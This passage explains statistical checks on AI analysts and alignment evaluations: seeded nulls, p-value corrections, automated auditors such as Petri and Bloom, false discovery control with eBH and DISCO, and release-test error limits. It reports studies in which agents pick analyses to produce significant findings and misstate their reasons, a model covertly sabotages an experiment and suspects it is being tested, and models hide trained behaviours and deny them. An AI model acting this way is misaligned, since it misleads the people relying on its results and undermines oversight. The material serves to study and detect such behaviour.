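Asher, Malzahn and colleagues ran 640 sessions on published null results for *Do Claude Code and Codex p-Hack?* (2026). The agents refused explicit requests to manipulate the analysis, but other wording got them to do it. A hospital that asks its AI to cheat and gets a refusal therefore learns little about how the AI will respond to the requests its staff will really make, such as "find us something we can present on Friday".

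An average score can also hide the problem. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), researchers had agents check whether published results could be reproduced, and nudged them to confirm the results. Overall accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.1% for Claude Code and from 62.1% to 74.1% for Codex. But on the tasks where the published result could not be reproduced, accuracy was only 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex. The overall score can hide these errors because most of the published results in the test could be reproduced, so an agent that tends to confirm results is usually right.

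Findings about one model may not apply to the next. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents personas for or against immigration. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found significant negative effects on support for welfare, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found significant positive ones. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona.

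But the researchers also gave GPT-6-Luna simulated data with no effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". It reported a significant result on 97 of 99 datasets. The newer model no longer responded to one kind of pressure but still responded to another, so the hospital has to repeat its checks with each new model and with the prompts its own staff use.

### Disagreement without any pressure

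AI analysts also disagree when nobody pressures them. Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents the same financial data, hypotheses and instructions, and got substantially different results. Ciprian attributes this to different but reasonable choices of method, not mistakes, in a blog post about their paper, *150 Claude Code Agents Got the Same Data. They Produced Different Results*. An earlier study with 164 human teams had found much the same.

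The number of estimates varies between runs too. In the immigration study, one Claude Code run produced 14 estimates and another produced 107. Codex runs produced between 2 and 58, with three stopping after two. On average, Claude Code produced 2.6 times as many estimates as its plans implied. Extra analyses are welcome in exploration but not in a confirmatory test.

Some of the variation is error. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), a test of agents that reuse neuroscience data, found that a few tasks were consistently hard but that most errors differed between repeated runs. The agents often made different kinds of mistakes each time.

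If the hospital's staff run the AI ten times and keep the run they like best, no single run's log will show that they chose among them.

### The records an auditor needs

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah measured how much the records help. They tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out research and write papers about it. The systems had to work out a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. The researchers invented this task so that the systems couldn't have seen it in training.

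They looked for four faults:

- Choosing easy tests: The systems could pick four of 20 datasets whose difficulty was hidden, though they could see the best earlier score on each. They tended to pick datasets with high earlier scores, or simply the first few on the list.
- Looking at the test data: The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so an honest method could be expected to score at most about 80% or 70%. Neither system peeked. But both sometimes made up their own datasets or used only part of the supplied data, without mentioning it in the paper.
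- Misusing measures of success: The researchers found no sign that the systems deliberately reported only flattering measures, but some choices were arbitrary and depended on the order in which the task listed the options.
- Selecting results afterwards: Both systems favoured experiments that did well on the test data, even when their training or validation results were weak.

The last fault most directly undermines a two-tier tolerance, because the test data were supposed to give an independent answer. In the hospital, the equivalent would be running five versions of an analysis on the held-out records and sending the pharmacist only the best result.

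Luo and colleagues then had a language model audit the work for these faults. Its accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing, when it had only the finished paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. The auditor was still wrong in about one case in four, so the hospital shouldn't rely on an automated reading of the logs alone. Both systems date from 2025, and newer ones may have different faults.

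An auditor at the hospital would need four records.

| Record | How the auditor reads it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Every run, including crashed and abandoned ones | Compare the number of runs with the number in the report | Someone reran the AI until the answer suited them |
| Every specification, with its estimate | Find where the reported estimate falls among the others | The AI reported the best of many |
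| The dated plan | Compare it with the final code, including exclusions and definitions | Someone changed the analysis after seeing the data |
| The decision rule | Apply it to the planned estimates | The verdict doesn't follow from the results |

It is best for the auditor to read the AI's conclusion last, because a fluent explanation of why the analysis had to change can make the change look harmless. The auditor will judge the change more fairly after seeing what the original plan would have produced.

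The logs should come from a program that the AI can't edit, and the auditor shouldn't take the AI's explanations at face value. Gunsilius and colleagues asked GPT-6-Luna for the most compelling finding about immigration and support for welfare. The model ran the same regression on six survey questions. After the first, it logged that continuing was a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". But it then chose the question about government responsibility for the unemployed because "it has the clearest negative estimate". The list of six regressions is more informative here than the model's stated motives.

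### When the AI also produces the data

All four records can look perfect even when the data contain errors. If a language model labels kidney injuries from doctors' notes, the hospital can follow its analysis plan exactly, with correct code, and still get the wrong answer because some labels are wrong.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, use the term "LLM hacking" for wrong conclusions that result, whether deliberately or accidentally, from how researchers set up a language model, such as their choice of model and prompt. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, collected 13 million labels from 18 models, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. They compared each conclusion with the correct one for that dataset.

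The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for about half. The models missed real effects more often than they produced false ones. Results with p-values near 0.05 were the least reliable, with error rates approaching 70%. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, although Baumann and colleagues found that even very accurate models could still lead to wrong conclusions.

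A researcher who wanted to cheat could choose among the models and a handful of rephrased prompts to get a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no effect, and to hide 98.1% of the real effects. For 68.3% of the real effects, the researcher could get a significant result in the wrong direction. No way of writing prompts was reliably safer, since the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk.

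An auditor who reruns the regression will get the same false result, so the hospital should keep a list of every model and prompt that anyone tried, and have doctors label a random sample of the notes. In the study, the false positive rate was around 10% with only 100 human labels and no AI labels, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and AI labels without a statistical correction.

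Corrections bring false positives down to the intended level, but they have increased the share of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. A study that would have missed 20% of real effects could then miss as many as 80%. The hospital might accept this for a finding the pharmacist will adopt, but not for the first screen.

### Seeded null datasets

Reading records takes time, and the auditor may miss faults, so the hospital can also test the AI directly by giving it data where the right answer is known. The simplest test uses a seeded null, a dataset from which someone has removed any effect. The hospital can make one by randomly shuffling the records of which patients received the drug pair, much as POPPER's developers shuffled columns of real data.

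Gunsilius and colleagues asked four current agents for a compelling finding from simulated trials with no effects. The agents reported a significant result between 54% of the time (Claude Opus 5.5) and 98% (GPT-6-Luna). The researchers also took data from three published studies, including a trial of a workplace wellness program, and gave GPT-6-Luna 102 versions in which the treatment could not have had an effect. It reported a significant result on 97% of them.

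The individual tests were sound. When the researchers ran code of this kind from GPT-6-Luna on new datasets without effects, it gave false positives only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. Nearly all the excess false positives came from choosing the analysis after seeing the results. The prompt had told the agents to discuss the exploratory nature of the finding, so an agent could choose its analysis this way and still keep to the rules of exploration. The failure would be giving the pharmacist the p-value without saying that the finding was exploratory.

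For a confirmatory test with a 1% limit, 299 seeded nulls with no false positives would give the hospital 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. For a 5% limit, 59 would be enough. This check resembles the simulations used to validate an updated analyst, but the AI has to do the whole job, including writing the conclusion, with the same prompt that staff use.

Running the same datasets with a neutral prompt and with one that presses for a result can help show why an AI reports false effects. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) separates an analyst's ability to find the truth from its willingness to follow the evidence. If the AI reports false effects with both prompts, it probably lacks the skill or has a faulty method. If it does so only under pressure, changing the prompt or not letting the AI make the final judgment may help more than a better statistical tool.

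Seeded nulls can't detect a false effect that depends on the real link between treatment and outcome. Suppose doctors prescribe the drug pair mainly to patients whose kidneys are failing. The real records will then show more kidney injury with the pair, even if the drugs are harmless. Shuffling removes that pattern along with any real effect, so an AI that always ignores this kind of bias would pass. The AI may also notice something odd. In early experiments by Gunsilius and colleagues, agents noticed that the number of records didn't match the documentation and spent time trying to reconcile them, so the researchers had to change the documentation as well.

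### Seeded true effects

An AI that never reports anything would pass every seeded null, so the hospital also needs datasets to which someone has added an effect, preferably the smallest that would matter.

Gunsilius and colleagues added an increase in employment to their simulated trials. When the increase was 6.2 percentage points, a test planned in advance detected it 79% of the time. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result every time, but this wasn't better, because in 12 of the 99 datasets it had picked an outcome that the treatment didn't affect. The auditor therefore has to check that the AI found the effect that was added.

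These datasets reveal excessive caution, which the earlier checks can't. In *NIBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on brain imaging data, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both had an overall accuracy of 73.1% when they judged scientific claims with access to data, but their mistakes followed different patterns. Claude was too certain in 18 judgments and too cautious in 11. If the hospital counted only total errors, it couldn't tell which of the two stages such a model was better suited to.

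The results apply only to effects like the ones added. An AI that detects a large rise in kidney injury across all patients may still miss a smaller one confined to patients over 80.

### Repeated runs

Running the AI several times on the same data shows how much its answer depends on chance. If seven of ten runs support a claim and three reject it, the hospital should report that split rather than pick one answer. But agreement between runs doesn't make an answer right. One claim in *NIBench* was about disease progression. Six of 36 people with two markers of Alzheimer's disease had developed dementia, compared with two of more than 340 without the markers. Claude classified the claim as supported in all three runs, and might well have done so in three more, but *NIBench* treats that answer as an error in weighing the uncertainty.

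Repeated runs become more informative when the data change. Gunsilius and colleagues use them to measure how strongly an AI selects its analysis for the result, and then to correct the p-value:

1. Take the AI's finished code and run it on many random subsets of the data.
2. Sort the subsets into those where the p-value is at least as low as the one the AI reported, and those where it is higher.
3. Start the AI afresh on some subsets of each kind, with the original prompt, and count how often it chooses the same analysis again.

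If the reported p-value is u, and the AI chooses the same analysis in a share a₁ of the favourable subsets and a₀ of the others, the corrected p-value is

u × a₁ / (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀).

If the two shares are equal, the AI's choice didn't depend on the result, and the p-value stays the same. In the example about support for the unemployed, the reported p-value was 0.0123. GPT-6-Luna chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsets but in 32 of 500 others, so the corrected p-value is about 0.030. That is still below the 0.05 threshold but above the hospital's threshold of 0.01.

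On the simulated trials without effects, a cautious version of this correction reduced false positives from 98% to 5.1%. This qualifies the rule that we can't test a hypothesis on the data that suggested it. The same data can provide a valid test if we can measure how the search chose the hypothesis, which we can do with a program that we can reset but hardly ever with a person.

New records are still better when the hospital can get them. With the 6.2-point effect on employment, the corrected test detected an effect only 49.5% of the time, compared with 79% for the planned test. The method also needs many fresh runs, 640 for each finding in the larger experiment. In 19 of the 99 datasets the AI never chose its original analysis again, so the correction could not be calculated. The correction also covers only the AI's own selection. If a member of staff looks at the results and rewrites the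 prompt, or if the doses are in the wrong unit in every subset, the corrected p-value will still be wrong.

### A verdict recomputed from the registered rule

The last check takes the least effort. Before the AI starts, the hospital registers which estimates count and which verdict each combination of them leads to. Afterwards, a short program that the AI can't change applies this rule to the estimates, and the auditor compares the program's verdict with the AI's. If they differ, the AI's conclusion can't go to the pharmacist as a confirmed finding, however sensible its reasons sound.

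Recomputing the conclusion from the plan's rule would catch a run that met the plan's requirements for "no support" but concluded "support". If the plan has no rule, as in 12 of Claude Code's 20 runs under pressure, the conclusion can't be recomputed, and the hospital should treat the result as exploratory.

The program can't check whether the estimates are right or the rule is sound. Under pressure, Codex's plans accepted the hypothesis if either of two measures of immigration gave a significant result in five of 20 runs, up from one. No threshold had changed, but if the two tests are independent, such a rule nearly doubles the chance of a false positive. A person therefore has to work out the error rate of the rule as a whole and approve the rule before the AI sees the data.

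## Searching for unwanted behaviours in alignment evaluations

An auditor can register a decision rule only for a question that someone has already thought of, but an AI model may do harmful things that nobody has imagined. The safety team at a company preparing to release a model therefore has to search for such behaviours before it can measure them, and it often uses another AI for the search. This work is exploratory, and many of the findings may be false, as with the hospital's overnight search.

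*Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, contrasts alignment evaluations, which look for unwanted behaviours, with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. Testers can show that a model can write a computer virus by getting it to write one. But to find out whether it will deceive its users, they have to guess the situations in which it might, and there are far too many to try them all.

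### How automated auditors work

In red teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave. AI systems now do much of this work. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, starts from a researcher's short instruction describing a situation to explore. An AI auditor then talks to the model under test, playing the users and simulating the results of any tools the model calls. If one approach doesn't work, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A third AI, the judge, scores each transcript for deception, flattery and other faults, and researchers read the worst transcripts.

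Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 instructions and called the evaluation "very provisional". Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people outside the company will see the results as neutral.

Petri's auditor steers conversations towards trouble, so the share that go wrong doesn't measure how often the model goes wrong in ordinary use. Anthropic built another tool, Bloom, to measure frequency. The researcher names one behaviour, and Bloom generates many scenarios around it and reports the share of conversations in which the behaviour is clearly present (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). They suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how widespread it is.

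Even Bloom's figure depends on the settings, so it means little without them. Gupta and colleagues instructed a model to show a quirk they call "increasing pep", then had different AIs conduct the conversations. On a ten-point scale, the model scored about six points higher than an ordinary model with most of these AIs, but only one point higher with GPT-5.

### A transcript, a frequency and a pattern

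In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for serious misbehaviour in simulated workplaces. In one transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it objected to. The transcript proves the model can do this, but one transcript can't show how often it does.

The researchers therefore ran the same scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 34% to 74% for its sabotage rate. Another model took a covert action in one run, and the remaining ten never did.

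Gemini's sabotage rate applies to one scenario and doesn't show that Gemini sabotages half of its work. Lynch and colleagues found the scenario by searching for failures and adjusting the details, largely using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They warn that another model's low rate may only mean that they didn't find the version of the scenario that would have led it to sabotage.

An auditor who claims to have found a pattern goes further, by naming the conditions under which a behaviour becomes more likely. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in 1% of conversations, whatever the topic, and an auditor holds 50 conversations on each of ten topics. There is a 61% chance that at least one topic will produce two or more dangerous answers. An AI that writes up the results may well report that the model is dangerous on that topic. If the developer then retrains the model on that topic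 alone, the model will be as dangerous as before on the other nine.

### How many reported patterns are false

At Google DeepMind, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how often AI-driven searches report patterns that aren't there. They gave the searching AI between 400 and 900 queries to the target model and one of five tasks:

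- When does the model write a longer recipe in French than in English?
- When does it answer without hedging words?
- When does it draw cats of one colour disproportionately often?
- When does it draw right-handed people disproportionately often?
- When does it correctly draw the mirror image of a pattern?

The searches used five methods. In self-report, the AI asks the target to describe its own behaviour. Uniform probing spreads the queries evenly over fixed categories, while repeated-sample probing asks each question several times and covers fewer categories. In adaptive red teaming, the AI chooses new queries based on earlier answers. An investigator agent also does this, and keeps a log of everything it has seen. None of the methods included a statistical test, so the AI reported whatever it judged to be a pattern.

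Nobody has a complete list of a model's real behaviours to check these reports against, so Madras and colleagues tried to replicate each reported pattern with 100 new queries. They counted a pattern as a true discovery if the new p-value was 0.05 or lower.

For the false discovery rate (FDR), they mainly used a different calculation, the Storey estimator. If a pattern isn't there, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of the false patterns will have p-values above 0.5, but few real ones will. Doubling the number of patterns above 0.5 therefore gives an estimate of how many are false. If an AI reports 20 patterns and six have new p-values above 0.5, about 12 of the 20, or 60%, are false.

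The five methods often had FDRs between 40% and 95%, and on individual tasks the FDRs ranged from 8% to 100%. The hospital could tolerate an FDR of 95% in a list of leads, but a developer who retrained a model based on such a list would mostly be correcting behaviours the model never had.

### The eBH procedure by hand

To filter the reports, Madras and colleagues used the eBH procedure, which Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, designed as a counterpart to Benjamini-Hochberg. It takes an e-value for each hypothesis, which is the bettor's winnings in the example of De Groot's die. With K hypotheses and a tolerance of alpha, the kth largest e-value has to reach

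K / (alpha × k).

The procedure finds the largest k for which this holds and reports the top k hypotheses.

Suppose a search has tested 20 possible behaviours. The five largest e-values are 150, 90, 70, 40 and 12, and the other 15 are below 3.

| Rank | E-value | Needed at a tolerance of 0.1 | Needed at a tolerance of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 200 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 90 | 100 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 70 | 66.7 | 22.2 |
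| 4 | 40 | 50 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 12 | 40 | 13.3 |

At a tolerance of 0.1, the third-ranked behaviour is the lowest that meets its requirement, with 70 against 66.7, so the procedure reports the top three. The first two fall short of the figures in their own rows but are still reported because both exceed 66.7. At 0.3, the procedure reports four behaviours and narrowly leaves out the fifth. At 0.05, every requirement would be twice as high as at 0.1, and the procedure would report nothing.

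If the procedure reports k behaviours at a tolerance of 0.1, each has an e-value of at least 200/k. Each false report adds 1/k to the false share of the list, and 1/k is at most that behaviour's e-value divided by 200. The e-value of an absent behaviour averages at most 1, so each absent behaviour adds at most 1/200 on average. Even if all 20 are absent, the false share averages at most 20/200, so the FDR is at most 0.1.

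This argument does not assume that the tests are independent. Behaviours in a language model overlap, and a model that writes longer French recipes for bread probably does so for cake as well. Benjamini-Hochberg guarantees its limit only when the tests are independent or related in certain ways, while eBH's guarantee holds however they are related. However, *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that the actual FDR of eBH is often far below the target, which reduces its power.

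### What the filter gained and lost

Madras and colleagues gave half of each search's queries to the AI for exploring. They used the other half to test the AI's candidates on new queries, then converted the p-values into e-values and ran eBH with a tolerance of 0.1.

| Search method | FDR on text tasks | With eBH | FDR on image tasks | With eBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 93% | 1% | 67% | 19% |
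| Uniform probing | 70% | 2% | 67% | 7% |
| Repeated-sample probing | 63% | 2% | 59% | 10% |
| Adaptive red teaming | 45% | 0% | 51% | 10% |
| Investigator agent | 27% | 2% | 53% | 10% |

On the text tasks, the FDR was far below the 10% target. On the image tasks, it was around the target, except for self-report. Madras and colleagues suspect that some of the searching AI's hypotheses were too vague to test properly.

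The searches also made 36% fewer true discoveries on average with eBH than without it. Each search had only half as many queries for exploring, and eBH's high threshold filtered out some real findings. With the conversion that POPPER uses, an e-value of 66.7 requires a p-value of about 0.00006.

### DISCO

Part of the loss comes from having to fix K in advance. A budget of 900 queries in batches of 30 is enough for 30 hypotheses, so K has to be 30, even if the AI spends several batches on some hypotheses and tests only 20. In the example with 20 behaviours, this raises the threshold for the third-highest e-value from 66.7 to 100. None of the e-values is then high enough for its rank, so the procedure makes no discoveries instead of three.

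The obvious remedy is to count the hypotheses afterwards, but the proof above treats K as a fixed number. An AI that sees a false hypothesis doing well by luck may stop proposing new ones, which makes K small just when that e-value is large. Madras and colleagues designed DISCO to allow counting afterwards by limiting what the AI can see. It works in rounds:

1. The AI proposes a behaviour, or picks one it has already tested. It fixes the statistical test for a new behaviour before generating any queries.
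2. The target model answers a batch of new queries.
3. A statistical test turns the answers into a p-value and then an e-value, which multiplies the behaviour's running total.
4. Testing of that behaviour stops if the total reaches 50, falls below 0.99 or has been through three rounds.
5. When the queries run out, eBH decides what to report, using the number of behaviours the AI actually tested.

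In the basic version, the AI that picks the next behaviour learns only whether each total is below 0.99, between 0.99 and 50, or at least 50, and never sees the target's answers. This keeps the number of hypotheses from depending on the exact e-values. The guarantee can still fail if a behaviour the target doesn't have reaches 50 by luck. Madras and colleagues calculated that the chance of this was at most about 3% per search on average. They also ran a version that shows the AI everything but has a weaker guarantee, and they averaged the results of the two.

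With a tolerance of 0.1, DISCO made about 7.1 true discoveries per search on the text tasks and 6.9 on the image tasks. A similar round-by-round search that fixed K in advance made 4.4 and 4.1, and the best of the older methods with eBH made 3.0 and 2.7. DISCO's FDR was about 1% or less, so it was also much stricter than the tolerance required.

On the mirror-image task, though, DISCO made about one true discovery per search, slightly fewer than the investigator agent with eBH. A simpler rule, which reports any behaviour as soon as its e-value passes 10, made 7.9 true discoveries on the text tasks, also with an FDR of about 1%. That rule has no FDR guarantee, and its FDR exceeded the target in a simulation where real behaviours were sparse. A developer searching a well-trained model for rare faults is probably in a situation closer to that simulation.

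### Errors that new queries reproduce

The five tasks are fairly harmless, and most of them involve behaviours that a few dozen queries can reveal. Deception and sabotage may be much rarer. If a model shows a behaviour in one conversation in 1,000, three batches of 30 queries have about a 9% chance of revealing it at all. Steering the conversation, as Petri does, may be the only practical way to find such rare behaviour.

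Replication also depends on how the AI writes its queries. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern may hold only for one way of generating prompts. For example, a claim about French recipes may hold for the requests the searching AI writes but not for those French cooks type.

Many safety-relevant behaviours need a judge, and a judge can make the same mistake on every new query. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) compares automatic labels with human review of what AI agents did. Agreement on whether an agent had genuinely verified its work was only 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human annotators agreed with each other no better. Judges can do well on other behaviours. For Bloom, the best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts. But if a judge mistakes jokes for lies, the false pattern will replicate as reliably as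 the hospital's misread column of doses, and eBH will report it.

The model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it suspected this in 12 of its 20 runs in the sabotage scenario. An add-on to the latest version of Petri makes the setup more realistic by running the model with the instructions and surrounding software it would have in real use.

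### Which tolerance suits a search

Setting the tolerance from the costs of error gives a very loose limit for a safety search. Suppose investigating a false alarm costs $5,000, and finding a real fault before release saves $500,000. A candidate is then worth investigating if its chance of being real is above 5,000/505,000, or about 1%. By this standard, even the self-report list from the text tasks would be worth investigating, although 93% of its entries were false.

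Misses are also common. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator could list ten guesses for each model and succeeded if any of them was right. It still found the behaviour in only 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat, and in 58% with the best additional tool.

A looser tolerance can't help with a behaviour that never gets listed as a candidate, but a different kind of search might. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator transcripts from Petri, its overall success rate dropped to 30.9%, but it found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. It found a behaviour related to animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60. Running both searches and pooling the candidates would probably catch more than either alone, but the list would be longer and include more false alarms.

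Madras and colleagues argue for a strict limit. They consider the unfiltered methods "practically unusable for tasks where reliability is paramount", and note that people come to distrust systems that seem unreliable. Engineers who have investigated eight false alarms may not check the ninth alarm carefully. An error also costs more once someone changes the model because of it. If needless retraining and the resulting delay cost $1 million, the same $500,000 benefit justifies retraining only when the candidate has at least a 67% chance of being real.

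A stricter tolerance also lost few true discoveries in the experiments. Lowering DISCO's tolerance from 0.10 to 0.025 reduced its true discoveries from 7.1 to 6.6 on the text tasks and from 6.9 to 6.7 on the image tasks. This is good evidence that strictness loses little when behaviours are as strong as these, but much weaker evidence for subtle behaviours, whose e-values would more often fall between the two limits.

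Both arguments seem right, because they concern different uses of the list. Investigators can work from a loose list, with a tolerance of 0.3 or higher, as long as they have time to get through it. Engineers who will retrain the model should get a strict one. Both lists can come from the same e-values, but the team has to choose both tolerances before seeing those values. In the worked example, the limit of 0.3 applies to the list of four as a whole, and the fourth behaviour alone may well be more doubtful than that.

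The safety team can deal with that fourth behaviour by querying its model again the same afternoon, whereas a hospital may wait months for new patients. If another batch of queries gives an e-value of 1.25, the running product rises from 40 to 50, and all four behaviours pass at a tolerance of 0.1. With e-values, the team can keep testing for as long as it likes.

*EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar separation into a system that diagnoses and repairs AI models. The system labels each proposed explanation of a fault as supported, refuted or inconclusive, and attempts repairs only for supported explanations. It then compares the repaired model with the original on held-out cases. The diagnosis is less well protected. Testing on separate cases is optional, and by default the system tests an explanation on the same cases that suggested it, which is circular even if the test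 was chosen in advance.

A safety team could label each candidate behaviour by whether it was seen in one steered conversation, counted in repeated runs of one scenario, or replicated as a pattern on new queries. Severe behaviour deserves investigation even if it was seen in only one steered conversation. Anthropic likewise treats individual cases of concerning behaviour as worth investigating regardless of the overall scores.

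Investigating a behaviour further may change how researchers describe it. In some Petri conversations, models tried to report their employers for wrongdoing. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was putting sugar in candy, which led Anthropic to suspect that the models were following a familiar story pattern more than trying to prevent harm. A team that had started retraining after reading the first transcript might have tried to correct the wrong thing.

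## Error limits for evaluations that decide a release

The search gives the safety team a list of behaviours to investigate. To release the model, the company needs evidence that each serious behaviour is absent or rare, and a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence of that. No later check can prevent the harm, because people start using the model straight away. The release decision therefore needs a strict error limit, but a company can easily set that limit on the wrong kind of error.

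### Whom the strict limit protects

Every statistical test has a null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the data make it implausible. In the hospital's tests, the null was that a drug pair has no effect. When testing an AI model for serious behaviours, it is usually a mistake to make the null that the model is safe, even though that is the obvious equivalent.

Suppose a company will accept a coding agent only if it covertly sabotages fewer than 1% of its tasks. The company tests the agent on 100 tasks. The agent's true rate, which nobody knows, is 3%.

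If the null hypothesis is that the agent's sabotage rate is at most 1%, and alpha is 0.05, the company needs to see four sabotaged tasks before it can call the agent unsafe. An agent with a 3% rate sabotages three or fewer tasks 65% of the time, and the company then releases it. If the company lowers alpha to 0.01, it needs to see five sabotaged tasks, and it releases the same agent 82% of the time. Lowering alpha makes the company more likely to release a dangerous agent, because alpha limits only false alarms about safe ones.

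If the null hypothesis is that the sabotage rate is 1% or more, alpha limits the chance of clearing a dangerous agent. In that case, 100 tasks are too few to clear any agent, even one that commits no sabotage in them, because an agent with a 1% rate would also commit none 37% of the time.

| Null hypothesis | What a small alpha prevents | What happens if the test is too small |
|---|---|---|
| The model is safe | Holding back a safe model | Dangerous models often pass |
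| The model is unsafe | Releasing a dangerous model | Even safe models often fail |

The choice of null hypothesis also affects how much testing a company eager to release will want to do, since it does best with a small test if the null is "safe" but has to run a large one if the null is "unsafe".

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that researchers should scrutinise every safety claim as though it were false, because some possible harms are irreversible. This seems right when an evaluation tests for sabotage. If the possible fault is only that the model writes longer recipes in French, delaying a good model would probably do more harm than the fault itself, so "safe" is a reasonable null hypothesis.

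### How many clean trials it takes

If a model shows a behaviour at rate r, and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials are all clean is (1 − r)^n. A higher rate makes a clean record less likely. The rate at which that chance falls to alpha solves (1 − r)^n = alpha, so

r = 1 − alpha^(1/n).

A model with a rate above r would produce n clean trials with probability less than alpha. With an alpha of 0.05, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than r. The hospital's figure of 299 seeded nulls comes from the same formula.

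| Clean trials | Upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If a test produces no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. Navaie cites a commercial aviation standard of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing that a system meets it would take about three billion hours without a catastrophic failure. Navaie offers the standard as an analogy and doesn't propose it as a target for AI.

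The formula needs independent trials, so the company has to decide what counts as one. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, tested a method for finding faults in a simulated system. The method raised no false alarms on 20 healthy parts, which puts the upper limit on its false alarm rate at 13.9%, below the 20% they had set beforehand. The main experiment ran 3.456 million simulated episodes, but Zhu and Chang counted parts because repeated episodes of the same part aren't independent evidence. Likewise, if 300 trials consist of 30 scenarios with ten wordings each, the evidence may be closer to 30 trials than to 300. With 30 trials and no errors, the upper limit is 9.5%.

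A trial also counts only if the behaviour could have happened. Zhu and Chang did not score parts that the simulated system had barely used, which excluded 17 of the 72 combinations of part and operating condition at the start. Similarly, if a coding agent crashes before it reaches the file it might have sabotaged, that task provides no evidence about whether it would have done so.

The limit applies only to cases like those in the sample. As Navaie points out, people can use a general-purpose model in endless ways, so no finite set of tests covers them all. Even a representative sample can hide a high failure rate in a small group. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) simulates an AI system that fails in 2% of ordinary cases but in 15% of cases for a group that makes up 1% of its use. An audit of 400 cases with an overall error limit of 5% clears the system 85% of the time.

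An auditor would need about 312 cases from that group to test it separately, and would have to sample about 31,200 cases at random to get that many. An auditor who already suspects the group can pick the 312 cases directly, which is one way the search can improve the release test.

### When the model has to pass every test

The company will want to test for more than sabotage. Suppose it tests for ten behaviours. With "safe" as the null and an alpha of 0.05, ten independent tests give a safe model a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. A Bonferroni correction would reduce that to 5% but would let more dangerous models through.

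Alpha needs no correction for multiple testing if each of the ten tests has "unsafe" as its null hypothesis and the model is released only if it passes all of them. A model that is unsafe in at least one respect has to pass the test for that behaviour to be released, and its chance of passing is at most alpha. The other nine tests can only lower its chance of release.

This rule can hold back most safe models. If the tests are independent and each has a power of 0.9, meaning that it clears a safe model 90% of the time, a safe model passes all ten with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. A company that holds back about two out of three safe models will soon want to drop some of the tests.

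A better remedy is to run more trials and allow a few failures. Each row of the table describes a test that can show, with 95% confidence, that a rate is below 1%. The last two columns are for a model whose true rate is 0.1% for every behaviour.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 5% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 42% |
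| 2 | 628 | 97% | 77% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 92% |

With about two and a half times as many trials, the good model passes all ten tests 92% of the time instead of 5%, and the protection against a bad one is the same.

The company has to choose the row before it starts testing. Suppose it plans to stop after 299 trials if there are no failures, and otherwise to continue to 473 and allow one failure. The chance of clearing a model with a 1% failure rate then rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

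### When the grader makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the company sees every failure, but it usually has an AI grader read the transcripts, and the grader can make mistakes. Suppose 1% of conversations contain the behaviour, and the grader flags 90% of those and 2% of the rest. In 10,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 that contain the behaviour and wrongly flag 198 of the 9,900 that don't, so 69% of its 288 flags would be false.

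A 2% false-positive rate is tolerable in a search, because someone will read the flagged conversations, but it is far too high for a release test that counts raw flags. A model that never misbehaves would have only a 0.2% chance of getting through 299 trials without a flag.

The company could correct the count instead:

true rate = (share flagged − false flag rate) / (share caught − false flag rate).

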